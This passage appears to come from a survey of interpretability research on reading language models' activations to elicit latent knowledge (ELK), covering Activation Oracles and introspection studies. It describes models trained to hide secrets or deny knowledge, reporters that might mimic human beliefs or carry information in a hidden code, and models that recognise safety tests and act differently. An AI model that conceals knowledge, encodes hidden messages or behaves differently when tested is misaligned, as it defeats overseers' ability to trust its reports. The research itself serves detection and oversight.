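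$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the existing one, so vectors from different layers and sources don't need separate calibration. From the next layer on, the reporter processes the result like any other token.

The training data contain about a million examples of three types. The first type is LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions. The second is seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement is true. In the third, the reporter receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict the words just before or after them. These examples can come from any text and need no labels. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one.

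The most demanding tests used models that conceal information. One set comes from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. A later set from the same group includes some models that act on the user's gender but deny knowing it, and some that decode and follow an encoded instruction without revealing it.

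Karvonen and colleagues trained the reporter only on the original model, then gave it activations from the secret-keeping versions. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, it did worse than the best method that doesn't read internals. That method has the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "The secret is".

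These tests meet two of the three requirements: the model uses the secret to choose its hints, and the experimenters know the secret. They don't meet the third, because an outsider who reads the conversation simply doesn't know the secret, whereas an evaluator of the SmartVault would confidently believe something false. A human simulator would have no plausible answer about the Taboo word, so it would be easy to detect. The reporter was also trained on correct answers, so its training never rewarded it for reproducing an evaluator's mistakes.

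Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their reporters often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. The survey also lists as a limitation that the learned mapping from activations to text may not generalize beyond its training data.

### Answering from a reconstructed prompt

A reporter can answer correctly without extracting anything the target model has inferred. Suppose the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and someone asks the reporter which currency the country uses. The reporter could recover the words "United States" from the activations and then answer "dollar" from its own knowledge.

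*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six kinds of questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate reporters. It compared a reporter trained with Pan and colleagues' method to an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text instead of activations.

| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
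|---|---|---|
| Activations from every token, after training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One token's activation, without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The original text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama given only these reconstructions again averaged 0.64 on the six tasks. The activations therefore preserve enough of the prompt for this strategy to work. The comparison doesn't prove that the reporter uses this strategy, because the reporter and the target are the same model and would contain the same information about currencies.

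To separate the target model's knowledge from the reporter's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people but did not train the reporter on them. In one version, each person's country and favourite food fitted the stereotypes associated with their name, and the reporter named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the reporter's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the attributes were invented words, the reporter scored zero on every question.

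In the reverse test, the reporter had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't. A faithful reporter would have had nothing to report, but this one got 12% to 45% of the answers right, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains part of these scores, though probably not the highest ones.

A reporter that works this way closely resembles a human simulator, except that it uses its own knowledge of the world instead of a model of human beliefs. In the SmartVault, it would reconstruct the footage and report that the diamond looks safe. Activation Oracles are partly trained to do the first step, reconstructing the input, because one of their training tasks is to predict the words that came before a set of activations.

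*ELK prize results* reports that some of the 197 proposals in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest for solutions to ELK included a penalty against this. A second model would try to reconstruct the observations from the activations the reporter uses, and the reporter would lose points if the second model succeeded. In ARC's counterexample, as in the one with the rigged camera, working out what a human will believe takes less information than working out what is true.

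### Evidence that reporters read more than the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on invented people with shuffled attributes. For the three open models, the reporters' average accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference. The prompt contained only a name, so a reporter couldn't have found these facts by reconstructing the prompt. The secret-keeping results also support this reply, since the secrets aren't in the prompt either.

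The low scores may partly reflect the test. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored near chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions. The facts may also not be fully present in the activations at the name. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on the target's activations did only about as well as the trained reporter. Together, the two studies suggest that a reporter can read some facts that only the target has learned, but often answers from its own training instead.

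In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data to make reconstruction less useful. They had another language model split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For example, the activations might already show that the target model is about to abandon its approach.

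On the researchers' benchmark, where 0 is chance, replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Reading five adjacent layers, using the target's own writing for the word-prediction task, and adding the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. When an original Activation Oracle had to explain why a model was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 using only the last token's activation and 2.10 using the activations of the last 50 tokens. The same language model scored below 2.10 when it read the full text, which is good evidence that the activations contributed something beyond the prompt.

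The study also shows that accuracy alone can underrate a reporter. On questions about whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, because it nearly always answered "No". But its relative preference for "Yes" tended to be higher when "Yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83. A critique earlier in 2026 had reported near-chance results on such tasks, which Bauer and colleagues attribute largely to this bias toward "No".

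The improved reporters still hallucinate frequently. Asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if it came up at least eight times raised accuracy on the Taboo task from 46.6% to 94.3%, but discarded about four fifths of the cases. Agreement helps when errors vary between samples, but it wouldn't expose a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time. On a set of narrow tasks, the reporters did no better than simple linear probes, even after additional training.

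Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, to become a better basis for training reporters. These autoencoders compress an activation into a written description and then reconstruct the activation from that description. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the accuracy of the reconstruction shows how much information the description carries.

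Several entrants to ARC's contest had proposed a very similar idea, to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second model guess the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses a hidden code, carrying information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. A description could then allow a good reconstruction even if its plain meaning was false. ARC thought that people could block the simple codes, but suspected that harder ones would remain whenever the observations leave part of the world undetermined.

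### Which contents a model can put into words

A reporter might have an easier job if the target model already stored some of its knowledge in a form ready for speech. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such contents in Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change to an activation would affect the words that the model goes on to produce, immediately or later. For layer $\ell$, they computed

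$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

The derivative measures how the activation at token $t$ affects the final layer at token $t'$. The average covers tokens and a thousand varied prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result to the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because an activation can lead to a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. An activation that tends to produce the word across many prompts is more plausibly a representation of the concept that the model can mention if the occasion arises. This method, called the Jacobian lens, corrects for the way representations change between layers, which the logit lens does not.

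When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. But the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognized suspicious search results as a prompt injection. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

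To test whether the model uses these contents, the researchers can swap the strengths of two words' directions in an activation, leaving the rest unchanged, or remove the contents altogether. After the removal, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the test. Removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it had not done so before.

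Most of what the model represents lies outside this set. Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at a time, and the words they correspond to form a meaningful list only in the middle layers. The words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they turn into the next word of the output in the last few. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of what the model could say.

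This is encouraging for a reporter that needs facts a model combines in several steps of reasoning, because those facts seem to pass through a form close to words. Facts that the model handles automatically may not, which is discouraging because working out a board from a list of moves or the next frame from a video could well be automatic in this sense. The lens also shows the words a model is disposed to output. A model trained to give the answers people believe might be disposed to output "safe" for a stolen diamond, and the lens would then show that word.

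### Reports about a changed activation

Researchers have also tested whether a model can report on its own activations. Lindsey (2026) added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and found that the model could sometimes report the addition. Critics replied that such edits may make "yes" a more likely answer to any question, or that the model detects only that something is unusual.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to address these objections. A prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the changed token or answer "none". The prompt text is the same in every case, so it doesn't reveal the answer, and a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't help.

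| Model | Correct token named | "None" when nothing was changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. Random vectors of the same size gave results below that level, so the models aren't just responding to a large disturbance. Writing the concept's word into the text, without changing any activations, also gave low scores. However, results varied a good deal around the averages. When the ten labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of unchanged cases. The researchers also chose the 300 concepts that the models had located best in a preliminary round, so the models would probably do worse on an arbitrary concept.

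Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads between changed and unchanged runs and found two groups of heads that produce the report. The 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influence which token it names. Redirecting the router heads' attention to a different token usually made the model name that token, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

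When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from an unchanged run, the models tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the location. Asking a model about its internal state can therefore miss information that a probe or a trained reporter could read from its activations.

The test covers only whether a model can locate a change that the experimenters made to its activations. It doesn't show that a model can report a belief about the world that it formed on its own, such as where a diamond is. A model might detect an edit to its activations at the sixth token and still repeat what the camera shows when asked where the diamond is.
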